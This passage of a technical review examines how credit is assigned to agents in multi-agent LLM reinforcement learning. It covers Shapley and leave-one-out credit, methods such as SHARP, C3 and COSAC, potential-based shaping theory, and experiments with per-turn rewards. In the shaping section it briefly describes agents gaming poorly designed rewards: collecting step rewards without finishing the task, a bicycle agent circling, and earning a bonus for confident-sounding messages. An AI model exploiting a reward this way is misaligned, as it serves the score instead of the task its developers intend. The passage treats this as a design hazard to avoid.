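| Success rate | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The Modeler adds nothing to any group, so its Shapley credit is 0. The Data Engineer adds 0.3 if it joins before the Analyst and 0.5 if it joins after. Each case occurs in half of the possible joining orders, so its credit is the average, 0.4. The Analyst adds 0.1 if it joins before the Data Engineer and 0.3 if it joins after, so its credit is 0.2.

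| Credit | D | M | A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Alone, the Data Engineer adds 0.3 over the defaults and the Analyst adds 0.1, but together they add 0.6, which is the full team's gain. The extra 0.2 disappears if either agent is removed, so leave-one-out credits it to both and overcounts the team's gain by 0.2. The Shapley value splits the extra 0.2 between them. Leave-one-out undercounts when agents duplicate each other. If either of two checkers would catch the same mistake, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero credit.

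An agent's credit can only be interpreted relative to its default. The Modeler gets zero because it does no better than its default, which also trains a model, so the zero doesn't mean that modelling is useless. If the defaults saved no files, the team would fail without any one of its members, and all three would get a leave-one-out credit of 0.8 and a Shapley credit of about 0.27.

For training, overcounting matters less than it seems to. A policy gradient uses an agent's credit to compare that agent's own actions, so the total across agents doesn't matter. Training on the Shapley value can even discourage a change that helps the team. Suppose the Data Engineer switches to a file format that the trained Analyst reads well but the default Analyst often can't load. The full team's success rate rises from 0.8 to 0.9, while the rate with the default Analyst falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The Data Engineer's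 leave-one-out credit rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but its Shapley credit falls from 0.4 to 0.35, because half the weight is on its contribution alongside the default Analyst. The Shapley value also takes more evaluations to compute, since ten agents form 1,024 possible groups, while leave-one-out needs only the full team and ten variations.

### Removing an agent from an LLM team

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which trains one model to act as both a planner and the workers that carry out its subtasks with search and coding tools. The name refers to the Shapley value, but the method computes leave-one-out credit. It masks one worker's contribution, has the model answer again, and subtracts the new result from the original. The worker's reward is 0.9 times the team's result plus 0.9 times this credit, with a small term for valid tool calls. The planner's credit is proportional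 to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, so a harmful subtask lowers the planner's credit no more than a useless one does.

With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks. The best baseline, MATPO, which trains a similar team on the shared result, averaged 30.81, so SHARP's relative gain was 5.7%. The paper's headline gains of 23.66% and 14.05% are larger because they are relative to the mean score of several baselines, some of them untrained. Most of the gain over MATPO comes from MuSiQue, the only benchmark with training questions, where accuracy rose from 47.00% to 50.76%. MuSiQue's test set has 200 questions, so the standard error of a single pass is about 3.5 points. Computing the credits nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds.

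After training, 12.96% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.40% had negative credit, which leaves about 83% at zero. Some of those calls were presumably useless, but a worker that found the same fact as another would also get zero. Negative credit can also be undeserved, because leave-one-out credit depends on the answer key. In one of the paper's examples of a harmful worker, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that no formal parties existed yet. Without the report, the model guessed "Democratic-Republican", which matched the answer key, so the worker received negative credit.

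To measure the Thinker's contribution, CCPO (Li, Tian and colleagues) also has the Solver answer from the question alone. The Thinker's credit is the pair's result minus the Solver's solo result. The Solver's credit can't be computed the same way, because removing the Solver leaves no answer, so its reward combines the pair's result with its solo result.

The researchers argue that this credit discourages free-riding, but by their own theorem, subtracting the solo result leaves the average update unchanged if that result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The Thinker's incentives are then the same as under a shared reward, and the possible benefit is less noise. Even that benefit is doubtful under GRPO, which already subtracts the average result for each problem. A solo score that was the same for every attempt would cancel out, and a fresh solo attempt each time would add noise. Any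 gain probably comes from CCPO's further shaping of the credit or from the Solver's blended reward.

With GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward by only 1.0 to 2.2 points across four base models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, another mathematics test, CCPO raised one model's accuracy from 20% to 35% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. CCPO also used more compute because it needs extra attempts.

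According to Zhang's survey, M-GRPO trains a main agent with several sub-agents and credits each agent by comparing results across different team compositions. It then uses ordinary GRPO advantages within each agent's own run, so the agents can be trained separately.

### Running the alternative or predicting it

Removing an agent measures the value of its presence rather than the value of what it wrote. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, prove that these two values differ by an offset that more runs can't shrink. Suppose two plans lead to success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, and an empty plan leads to 0.2. Comparing each plan with the empty one gives credits of +0.5 and +0.3. These credits rank the plans correctly, but both are positive, even though the agent would do better to avoid the second plan.

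Their method, C3, compares messages with other messages that the same agent could have written. It restores the run to the point just before the message, samples several alternatives from the policy, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. An alternative's advantage is its average result minus the average result of the others. (Zhang's survey describes an LLM estimating the altered run, but C3 actually executes it.)

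In C3's main experiment, a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor solves the problem. For each problem, C3 samples two plans and four solutions to each. If three of the four solutions are right under the first plan and only one is right under the second, the plans get credits of +0.5 and −0.5. Under the first plan, each right solution gets 1 minus the average score of the other three, or +0.33, and the wrong one gets −1. The same eight results determine both agents' credit. Because four solutions share each plan, the agents write 10 messages per problem, compared with 16 for eight separate runs.

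Trained with C3, a team of Qwen3-4B models scored 82.8% on MATH500, averaged over five training runs. Multi-agent GRPO scored 74.5%, and a method with a central critic scored 69.3%. All three used eight complete results per problem. These runs limited each message to 512 tokens, and the gap between C3 and multi-agent GRPO nearly disappeared when the limit was 2,048. At that limit, the untrained model scored 88.5%, C3 scored 89.5%, and multi-agent GRPO reached 89.0% before its training collapsed. Much of C3's 8.3-point lead over multi-agent GRPO may therefore reflect better use of a tight length limit. With the longer limit, C3 still used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic-based method.

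Chen and colleagues also tested how accurate the credits were. They ranked alternative messages using four continuations each, then compared the rankings with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement. Two references of 16 correlated with each other at only 0.73, so the result for four continuations was close to the highest that could be expected in practice. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29.

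That accuracy doesn't hold for teams with more agents. It was measured by splitting each message's four continuations in half and checking whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages the same way.

| Team | Agreement between halves | Variance of true values | Noise variance, 4 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 3 agents | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 5 agents | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
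| 10 agents | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The noise only doubles from two agents to ten, but the real differences between messages almost vanish. In the ten-agent team, the first agent only restates the problem, and the nine others can repair a poor restatement. Given these variances, it would take roughly 65 continuations per message for the real differences to be as large as the noise. If so many are needed, it may be better not to train the first agent than to measure its credit.

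COSAC avoids paying for new results. It fits a model in which the team's reward is a sum of separate contributions, one per agent:

$$\hat f(a) = \sum_k \hat\varphi_k(a_k)$$

Messages rarely repeat exactly, so COSAC first groups them, by the chosen answer in multiple-choice questions and by text similarity in coding. A single regression on the existing batch then estimates the contributions. Next, COSAC samples later agents' responses to an agent's actual message and to alternatives, and scores these continuations with $\hat f$ instead of running the checker. An agent's credit thus includes both its own contribution and its influence on later agents.

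The sum leaves out the effects of cooperation between agents. If COSAC fitted it to all eight combinations in the worked example, the estimates would be 0.4, 0 and 0.2, the same as the Shapley values, but every predicted success rate would be off by 0.05. The errors can be much larger. In one test game, two agents scored only if their choices were both odd or both even, so neither choice had any value alone. Adding terms for pairs of choices raised the share of reward variation the model explained from 18% to 64%, but the number of such terms grows quickly with team size.

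Deshmukh and colleagues measured *training regret*, which is 1 minus the average reward over training. When four small agents answered ten science questions and earned a reward for agreeing on the right answer, COSAC's regret was 17% lower than that of multi-agent GRPO, the next best method. On ten coding tasks, COSAC's regret was 61% lower, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance ($p = 0.051$), and one task accounted for 81% of the gain in average reward. The two methods finished with the same reward in 22 of 30 coding runs. In simulated games, multi-agent GRPO was slightly better for teams of two, and COSAC was clearly better for teams of six or more.

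C3 came last in those games, although it performed best in its own paper. The two papers use its budget of reward evaluations differently. In Deshmukh's version, C3 reruns the later agents separately for each agent, in addition to the original runs, and each rerun uses one evaluation. In Chen's version, the two agents share the same eight results. Sharing works well for two agents, but a tree with only two alternatives for each of ten agents would have 1,024 branches.

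### One scale for the team, or one for each agent?

Once each agent has a reward, training methods differ in which rewards they compare. MAPPA normalises the returns of all agents together, while Dr. MAS, another method from 2026, normalises each agent's rewards separately. According to Zhang, Dr. MAS found that a shared baseline fits none of the agents well when their rewards differ, which makes gradients unstable. Separate normalisation improved accuracy on mathematics by 5.6% and kept training stable where ordinary multi-agent GRPO diverged.

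For example, in a hypothetical batch, the Data Engineer takes three turns and the Analyst takes one. The Data Engineer's returns at its first turn are higher simply because they add up more scores.

| Agent and run | Return | Advantage, pooled | Advantage, per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Engineer, worse run | 1.8 | +0.69 | −1 |
| Data Engineer, better run | 2.2 | +1.24 | +1 |
| Analyst, worse run | 0.4 | −1.24 | −1 |
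| Analyst, better run | 0.8 | −0.69 | +1 |

Pooling reinforces both of the Data Engineer's runs and discourages both of the Analyst's. The constant part of each agent's advantage cancels over many batches, as the bonus for early turns does, but within one batch it is larger than the difference the agent should learn from. MAPPA creates the mismatch that Dr. MAS warns about because it sums scores over different numbers of turns.

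Separate normalisation also has a drawback. Each agent's statistics come from fewer samples, and if one agent's returns are all nearly the same, normalising them inflates trivial differences, as GRPO does in small groups. SHARP normalises by agent, while C3 needs no common scale because it compares only messages written at the same point. Pooling also doesn't explain every collapse. In Chen's experiment, multi-agent GRPO fell from 89.0% to 1.9% on MATH500, although both agents received identical rewards, so a mismatch between their rewards could not have caused the drop. Training MAPPA's team with pooled and with separate normalisation, on the same coach scores, would settle the question directly for MAPPA.

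### Is a judge's blame causal?

C3 and the leave-one-out methods compare the actual result with a second one, whereas MAPPA's coach only reads the record of what happened. The coach assigns blame by rules, such as blaming the Data Engineer when X_test.pkl is missing. Zhang proves two propositions relevant to whether such blame can be causal.

The first result, which sampled continuations rely on, is that replaying from a fully restored state under the same conditions identifies an action's effect relative to a chosen alternative.

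The second is that a text log alone may leave even the sign of the effect undetermined. Suppose that a server is in mode 0 or mode 1 with equal chance, and the log doesn't show which. The agent's action always happens to match the mode, and every run succeeds. Two different worlds fit this log equally well:

| | Mode 0, action 0 | Mode 0, action 1 | Mode 1, action 0 | Mode 1, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
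| In the log? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| First world | Success | Success | Failure | Success |
| Second world | Success | Failure | Success | Success |

In the first world, action 1 always works and action 0 works half the time, so choosing action 1 raises the success rate by 0.5. In the second world, choosing action 1 lowers the success rate by 0.5. More logs wouldn't help tell the two worlds apart, because the cases where they differ never occur.

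A judge can escape this result only by using information that the log doesn't contain. In the missing-file case, the log shows that the Data Engineer never saved the file, and the judge can add the fact that opening a file that doesn't exist will fail. Blame of this kind is reliable when the record is complete, the mechanism is predictable, and the alternative is obvious. Even then, the judge can identify the omission as the cause of the error but can't tell how much correcting it would raise the success rate. If the Analyst would have failed half the time even with the file, saving it raises the success rate by only half as much as it would if the Analyst always succeeded with it.

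A weak but plausible modelling choice is harder to assess. Suppose the Modeler trains a random forest, the final ROC-AUC is 0.71, and the judge marks the Modeler down for not using gradient boosting. The log contains no result for gradient boosting on these data. It might have reached 0.80, or the labels might be too noisy for any method to pass 0.72, or the Data Engineer might have dropped the most useful column. The judge is relying on which method usually does better on similar tasks, not on evidence from this run.

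In this team, a replay could often settle how to divide the credit. Chen and colleagues require a system to record everything that affects later steps, or to resample it if it is random. A copy of the shared folder as the Data Engineer left it would restore the files, and training with several random seeds would account for randomness. The Modeler could then try both algorithms. A live website or an outside database can't be guaranteed to meet this requirement, because part of its state is hidden.

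Direct evidence on how well a judge's scores match replays comes from a single agent rather than a team. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) replayed steps in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with the original action and four alternatives. A 72-billion-parameter judge had scored each step −1, 0 or 1. The median within-run rank correlation between its scores and the replayed effects was 0.114. That is reliably above zero but very weak, and part of it may reflect the type of action or the stage of the run. For a hindsight score adapted from HCAPO, the median was 0.019, indistinguishable from zero.

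Part of the disagreement comes from noise in the replays, because this comparison used only three continuations per action. Haiyue Zhang later ran two independent sets of 16 continuations per action, for a total of 27,520 across 172 steps. The rank correlation between the two sets was only 0.330 across all steps, and 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. The judge's median correlation rose to 0.775 when compared with these deeper replays, but only 13 of 43 runs had enough variation to calculate it, and the interval extended down to zero. The judge may be better than 0.114 suggests, but nobody has shown that it is good. In 30 failed runs, changing the action at the step the judge scored lowest led to success 3.5 percentage points more often than changing it at a random step, but the interval again included zero.

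Training can limit the effect of such uncertain blame, as Li, Tian and colleagues do in SEPO, a second method in their CCPO paper. The Thinker and the Solver score themselves and each other, and the scores determine each agent's share of the credit or blame. The checker's verdict adds +1 or −1 to both agents' rewards, while the adjustment for an agent's share has a weight of only 0.2, too small to turn a failure into a positive reward. The low weight limits the harm from bad judgements, but also the benefit of good ones. On MATH500, SEPO scored 1.4 points above the shared reward with one model, matched it with another, and scored 0.2 points above it with a mixed pair.

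## What does theory say about when per-action rewards help?

Rewarding individual actions can change what an agent learns to do, as well as how fast it learns. If every step that looks sound earns a reward, the agent may collect the most reward by taking many such steps and never finishing the task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards avoid this risk.

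### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Their method, *potential-based shaping*, starts from a *potential* $\Phi$, which can be any function that gives each state a number. When an action takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the training program adds this amount to the original reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the additions over a run of $T$ actions come to

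$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. This is the same for every run that starts from $s_0$, so the best policy stays the best. Discounted sums cancel in the same way.

For example, let the potential be 0.6 while the Data Engineer's training files are in the shared folder, and 0 otherwise. If the agent saves the files, deletes them and saves them again, a plain bonus of 0.6 per save would give it 1.2 in total. The potential-based version subtracts the first 0.6 when the agent deletes the files, so deleting and saving again gains nothing. It subtracts the second 0.6 when the run ends.

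Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe a badly chosen bonus. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless we know more about the environment. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) assume that the environment is deterministic, so an action that once led to success from some state can do so again. They reward actions that were more common in past successes than in past failures. This reward isn't a difference of potentials, but they prove that adding it to the outcome reward preserves the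 best policy under their assumption. Their method made one robot-control model learn about twice as fast. The assumption doesn't hold for an agent that browses live websites.

A judge's free-form scores don't meet the condition for potential-based shaping either. MAPPA sums its coach's ratings, so three mediocre turns could earn more than one good one. The ratings also replace the task's own reward instead of supplementing it.

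An LLM agent's state can include its whole transcript, so the running total of the judge's scores is a valid potential, and each score is the change in it. The condition fails because this potential doesn't return to zero when the run ends. The training program could force it to zero by subtracting the accumulated total from the last reward. But an action's return-to-go would then both add and subtract that action's own score, so the score would no longer affect the credit for the action.

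The same thing happens with any potential. With undiscounted returns-to-go, shaping changes $G_t$ to $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline, which can reduce noise but leaves the average update unchanged. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that learners that estimate each action's value make the same updates with shaping as they would without it if the potential were added to their initial estimates. A good potential therefore starts the learner closer to the right values without changing its goal. The ideal potential would equal the value of the optimal policy, because the best action in any state would then earn zero on average and every worse action would immediately earn less.

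### What a fixed dataset loses without step rewards

Shaping theory covers the goal of training but not how many runs training takes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study the number of runs needed in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, for *offline* learning, in which the learner has a fixed dataset and can't try new actions. They compare data that give the true reward for every action with data that give only each run's total reward.

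With totals alone, the learner can still estimate step rewards by regression. From a set of candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

Here $\tau$ is a run and $R$ is its total reward, which lies between 0 and 1. An ordinary algorithm for step rewards can then use $\hat r$ in place of the true rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

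$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}_O|}}$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $J(\pi)$, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ | The policy's expected total under the true and the estimated rewards |
| $\lesssim$ | "At most", up to a constant factor |
| $H$ | The horizon, or number of actions in a run |
| $C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})$ | Coverage: the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, did |
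| $\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert$ | The number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one |
| $\delta$ | The probability that the guarantee fails |
| $\lvert\mathcal{D}_O\rvert$ | The number of runs in the dataset |

The number of runs needed for a given error grows in proportion to the coverage ratio and to $H^3$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps could therefore require eight times as many runs, but the growth is polynomial rather than exponential.

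The improvement over earlier analyses is in the coverage term. Suppose the data come from choosing one of two actions at random at each step, and the state records only the step number. A policy that always takes the first action takes it twice as often as it appears in the data, so the ratio is 2 for a run of any length. But over $H$ steps, the policy's exact sequence of actions is $2^H$ times as likely under the policy as in the data, which is 1,024 times for ten steps and about $10^{15}$ times for fifty. Earlier bounds typically depended on this ratio for whole sequences.

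Run totals can be enough to compare policies if the data have good coverage. Without it, errors in the estimated rewards can cancel within a run and go undetected. The estimate might be 0.3 too high for one step and 0.3 too low for another, and a new policy might take only the first. Suppose instead that the data contain two routes into a state and two routes out of it, in all four combinations. If the estimate is 0.3 too high for one route in and correct for the other, no error on a route out can make the totals correct for both. At least one combination then has the wrong total, which the regression can detect. The estimates for single steps can still be wrong, but only in ways that barely affect the comparison between policies.

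Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, estimate more exactly how many more runs are needed without step rewards. If each step reward lies between 0 and 1, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy on an $H$-step task takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs with only total rewards. The known lower bound with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Theorists consider this extra factor of $H$ modest, but for a 50-step task it could mean something like 50 times as many runs in the worst case, which might be expensive.

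These guarantees assume that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. Suppose instead that a lock has $H$ two-position switches and opens only if every switch is right. With a reward for each switch, a single run reveals the whole combination, because if one position is wrong, the other must be right. With only the outcome, about one in $2^H$ random runs succeeds, and every failed run gets the same reward. Ren and Xie prove that learning from such all-or-nothing outcomes can require exponentially many runs, even in a deterministic environment where the data cover each action well. By their formula, getting within 1/8 of the best possible success rate on a 20-step task takes at least 262,144 runs.

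Many agent tasks partly share this structure. For example, the data-science team fails if it lacks the test file, the model or a working script. But an agent can often notice and repair a mistake, which makes its task easier than the lock.

### Why advantages are safer than Q-values

Most developers of LLM agents don't have true step rewards, so they estimate how good an action is and use the estimate as a reward. The second result from Jia and colleagues is about which estimate to use. For any policy $\mu$, the Q-function $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\mu$. The value $V^\mu(s)$ is the expected total reward from following $\mu$ from $s$ onwards. The advantage is the difference, $A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$.

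They prove that a policy that maximises the expected sum of advantages is also optimal for the original task, even if $\mu$ is a poor policy. This follows from the cancellation behind potential-based shaping. An action's advantage is its own reward plus the average change in $V^\mu$, so it is a shaped reward with $V^\mu$ as the potential. A Q-value doesn't subtract the value of the state where the action was taken, so summing Q-values rewards the agent again at every step for being in a promising position.

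In their example, an agent chooses between states b and c and gets no reward for the choice. It then takes one more action, which can earn 1 or 0 in b, and 2/3 or 1/2 in c. The best plan is to go to b and earn 1. The policy $\mu$ goes to b but takes the worse action in both states, so it would earn 0 in b and 1/2 in c. The table adds up the two steps for an agent that takes the better second action.

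| Route | True total | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Training on Q-values favours c and loses a third of the achievable reward because it counts part of the reward for the route through c twice. The first step gets credit for the 1/2 that $\mu$ would earn from c, and the same 1/2 is counted again later as part of the 2/3. The advantages along a route add up to its true total reward minus a constant, the value of $\mu$, which is zero here.

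Q-values and advantages rank actions from the same state in the same order, so the problem arises only when training sums Q-values over a run. A judge that rates how promising the situation looks after each action estimates something like a Q-value. Its ratings become closer to advantages if the training program subtracts the rating of the situation before the action.

### When the agent has to find its own data

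An agent in *online* learning collects its own data, so it has to find good actions by exploring before it can learn from them. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves a positive and a negative result for this setting.

The positive result depends on *coverability*, the best coverage ratio that any single dataset could achieve for all the candidate policies at once. The agent doesn't need to have this dataset. If coverability is low, the paper's algorithm can find a near-optimal policy from outcomes alone, using only about $H$ times as many runs as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards. It follows a new policy up to some step, then switches to a fixed reference policy, and repeats this for every possible switching point.

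The algorithm also has to estimate rewards and plan its exploration together. Suppose the first step of a two-step task always gives a reward of 0.20, and the second gives 0.20 for action 1 and 0.19 for action 2. Another candidate reward function gives 0 for the first step, then 0.38 for action 1 and 0.39 for action 2. If the agent has only tried action 2, both functions fit its total of 0.39. If it adopts the second function, it expects only 0.38 from action 1, so it may never try that action and discover the error. A process reward model trained on an agent's past runs could fail in the same way.

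The negative result is an exponential gap between outcome and per-step feedback. It needs only two steps, and the agent even knows in advance how its actions change the state. The environment hides a direction $v$ in $d$-dimensional space, and the agent picks a direction $a$ from a long list that includes $v$. All the directions have length 1, so the inner product $a \cdot v$ is 1 for a perfect match and lower for anything else. The average rewards for the two steps are

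$$R_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[1 + a\cdot v + \max(0,\ a\cdot v - b)\big], \qquad R_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[1 - a\cdot v\big]$$

The threshold $b$ is high enough that the last term of $R_1$ is zero for every direction on the list except $v$. With step rewards, the agent can use $R_2$ as a hint about how close its guess was, and about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs are enough. In the total, the hints cancel:

$$R_1 + R_2 = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\max(0,\ a\cdot v - b)$$

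Every wrong guess now has the same average outcome, however close it was, so the agent can do little better than try the directions one by one. The number of directions can grow exponentially with $d$, and with the values in the proof it can exceed 600 million when $d = 100$. The example is contrived because the hints have to cancel exactly in the total. If they cancelled only partly, the agent could follow what remained, although it would need more runs than with step rewards.

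Whether more frequent rewards help also depends on the form of the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each run into $m$ equal segments and gives the agent one reward per segment. It extends *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025), which covered small sets of states. If the feedback is a noisy sum of the segment's step rewards, using more segments hardly helps. If the feedback is a yes or no, with yes more likely as the sum rises, the reward lost during learning contains the factor $e^{H r_{\max}/2m}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a step reward. With 40 steps and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, this factor falls from about 22,000 for one segment to about 12 for four. In a long segment, the chance of a yes can be so close to 0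 or 1 that one better action barely changes it.

### Which results apply to LLM agents?

The results for fixed data and for exploration are consistent, because good coverage means that someone has already done the exploring. In the hidden-direction task, a dataset with a coverage ratio of 10 for the best policy would contain the right direction in at least a tenth of its runs, and a learner could find it from the total rewards, whereas an exploring agent has to come across that direction first.

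| Data | Outcome | Coverage | Extra cost of having only outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (Jia and colleagues, Ren and Xie) | Sum of step rewards | Good | Polynomial; about one factor of $H$ |
| Fixed (Ren and Xie) | Success only if every step is right | Good for single actions | Can be exponential in $H$ |
| Exploration (Chen and colleagues) | Sum of step rewards | Achievable (low coverability) | About one factor of $H$ |
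| Exploration (Chen and colleagues) | Sum of step rewards | Not achievable (high coverability) | Can be exponential in $d$ |

LLM agents usually train on fresh runs, so they have to explore, but pretraining gives them some initial skill. An agent that gets each of 20 necessary steps right 90% of the time completes all of them in 12% of its runs, and can learn from those successes. If it gets each step right only half the time, it succeeds about once in a million runs. Step-level information can therefore help most on tasks the agent almost never completes.

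Coverage is harder to guarantee for LLM agents than it appears from these theorems. Jia and colleagues point out that if the state contains everything written so far, as it does for a language model choosing tokens, the coverage of single actions reduces to the coverage of whole runs. In the two-action example, the ratio for ten steps would rise from 2 to 1,024. Some tasks may allow a more compact state. For example, what the Analyst can achieve depends mostly on the files in the shared folder, and many different transcripts lead to the same files. But the agent chooses its actions based on the transcript, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to the more compact state.

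Another assumption is that true step rewards exist and that process supervision reveals them. In a task with only a pass-or-fail goal, the true reward for every action before the last is zero, and revealing those zeros wouldn't help. A coach instead estimates an action's value, so the result about advantages is the most relevant for agents.

Agent training plausibly meets some of the other conditions. The total reward is bounded, a reliable checker gives unbiased outcomes, and a large network can probably represent a good reward function. But the guarantees for learning from outcomes apply to specially designed algorithms, not to GRPO or REINFORCE++. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from the limitations of current algorithms. This is compatible with the noise in the earlier toy calculation, since a per-action reward can help a simple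 algorithm even if a better one wouldn't need it.

The polynomial bound for fixed data and the exponential gap in exploration both compare outcomes with step rewards that are correct, at least on average, so neither covers biased scores from a judge. The result about advantages allows for errors, but its guarantee is weak because the loss can be as large as $2H\sqrt{C}$ times the root-mean-square error of the estimates, where $C$ is the coverage ratio for the worst-case policy. A coach that rates actions in steps of 0.1 can't be precise enough for this bound to guarantee a small loss. For ten steps and a ratio of 2, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.0035, on a scale where the total reward is at most 1.

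This is a worst case, and some biases do no harm. If a judge overrates each action by exactly the change in some potential, the errors cancel over the run. But if it adds 0.1 for every confident-sounding message, the errors don't cancel, because the agent can earn the bonus at each turn.

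## Do experiments show that per-action rewards save samples?

In several experiments, agents trained on per-action rewards learned more from the same number of runs than agents trained on outcomes alone. The clearest saving was on a simulated shopping site, where per-action rewards cut the number of rollouts by about half but required training a second language model alongside the agent. None of these experiments demonstrates a saving in total compute, and one of the best results on long tasks came from outcome rewards alone, with a very large number of rollouts.

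A fair test would train two agents, one with per-action rewards and one without, using the same base model, tasks, rollout budget and outside help, and count the rollouts each needs to reach a given score. Each study below departs from this design in some way, and these departures matter about as much as the scores when interpreting the results.

### The same rewards, paid at different times

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful design. It compares three reward schemes. A terminal reward depends only on the final result. A delayed reward adds scores for the intermediate turns but gives the whole sum at the end. A per-turn reward gives each score at the turn it applies to. In principle the delayed and per-turn totals are identical, so any difference in performance between them comes from the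 timing of the credit, while the difference between terminal and delayed rewards comes from the information in the intermediate scores.

| Task and training method | Terminal | Delayed | Per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer (GRPO) | 0% | 33.5% | 50.1% |
| Up to four turns of search (PPO) | 43.2% | 42.9% | 44.7% |
| The same, with each turn as a separate training example (PPO) | 33.5% | 28.0% | 29.3% |
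| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (PPO) | 38.3% | 50.8% | 65.6% |

In the first experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after a single Wikipedia search. The search turn earned a reward of 0.2 if the call worked and another 0.5 if the results contained the answer. Each method had 21 attempts per question, 300 training steps and ten training runs. Training on the outcome alone left the agent at 0%, below the untrained model's 4.7%, because the agent had stopped making valid searches. The 50-point gap between the first and last columns therefore mostly reflects the baseline's collapse.

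The 16.6-point gap between delayed and per-turn rewards is more informative. Under the delayed reward, the credit for a useful search can raise the probability of everything in the attempt, including a wrong answer written after it. The per-turn version bases the answer's credit only on the outcome. It also normalises the search scores and the outcomes separately, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of timing.

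This version of GRPO can't save rollouts on longer tasks because it compares several actions from the same state at every turn. With groups of $G$ actions, a task of $K$ turns takes $G^{K-1}$ rollouts. When $G = 21$, two turns need 21 rollouts, but four would need 9,261.

The PPO experiments avoid the branching because a critic can use a reward at any token. The search agent had up to four turns per run and trained for 500 steps of 512 runs, or 256,000 rollouts. The open model GPT-OSS-120B was given the correct answer and scored all the turns of a run in one call. Each turn gained 0.1 for correct format or lost 0.2 for incorrect format, gained 0.3 for useful information, and lost 0.1 for every search so far, including the current one. A well-formatted, useful first search therefore scored 0.3, the second 0.2 and the third 0.1.

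Across five training runs, the agent with per-turn rewards learned faster in the first 100 steps and then kept improving, while the other two agents fluctuated and sometimes got worse. Batches were the same size, so it also learned faster per rollout. Wei and colleagues don't report how many rollouts each method needed to reach a given accuracy, so their curves don't show what proportion of rollouts per-turn rewards saved.

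Final average accuracy over seven sets of questions rose only slightly, from 43.2% to 44.7%. That is a gain of 1.5 percentage points, and the 3.5% in the paper is the relative increase. The comparison is also less controlled than the design suggests. The outcome-only score comes from a checkpoint another team released, and the delayed score is copied from that team's later paper. That delayed reward used rules to check retrieval and format, with no judge and no penalty for searching, so its total differs from the total per-turn reward.

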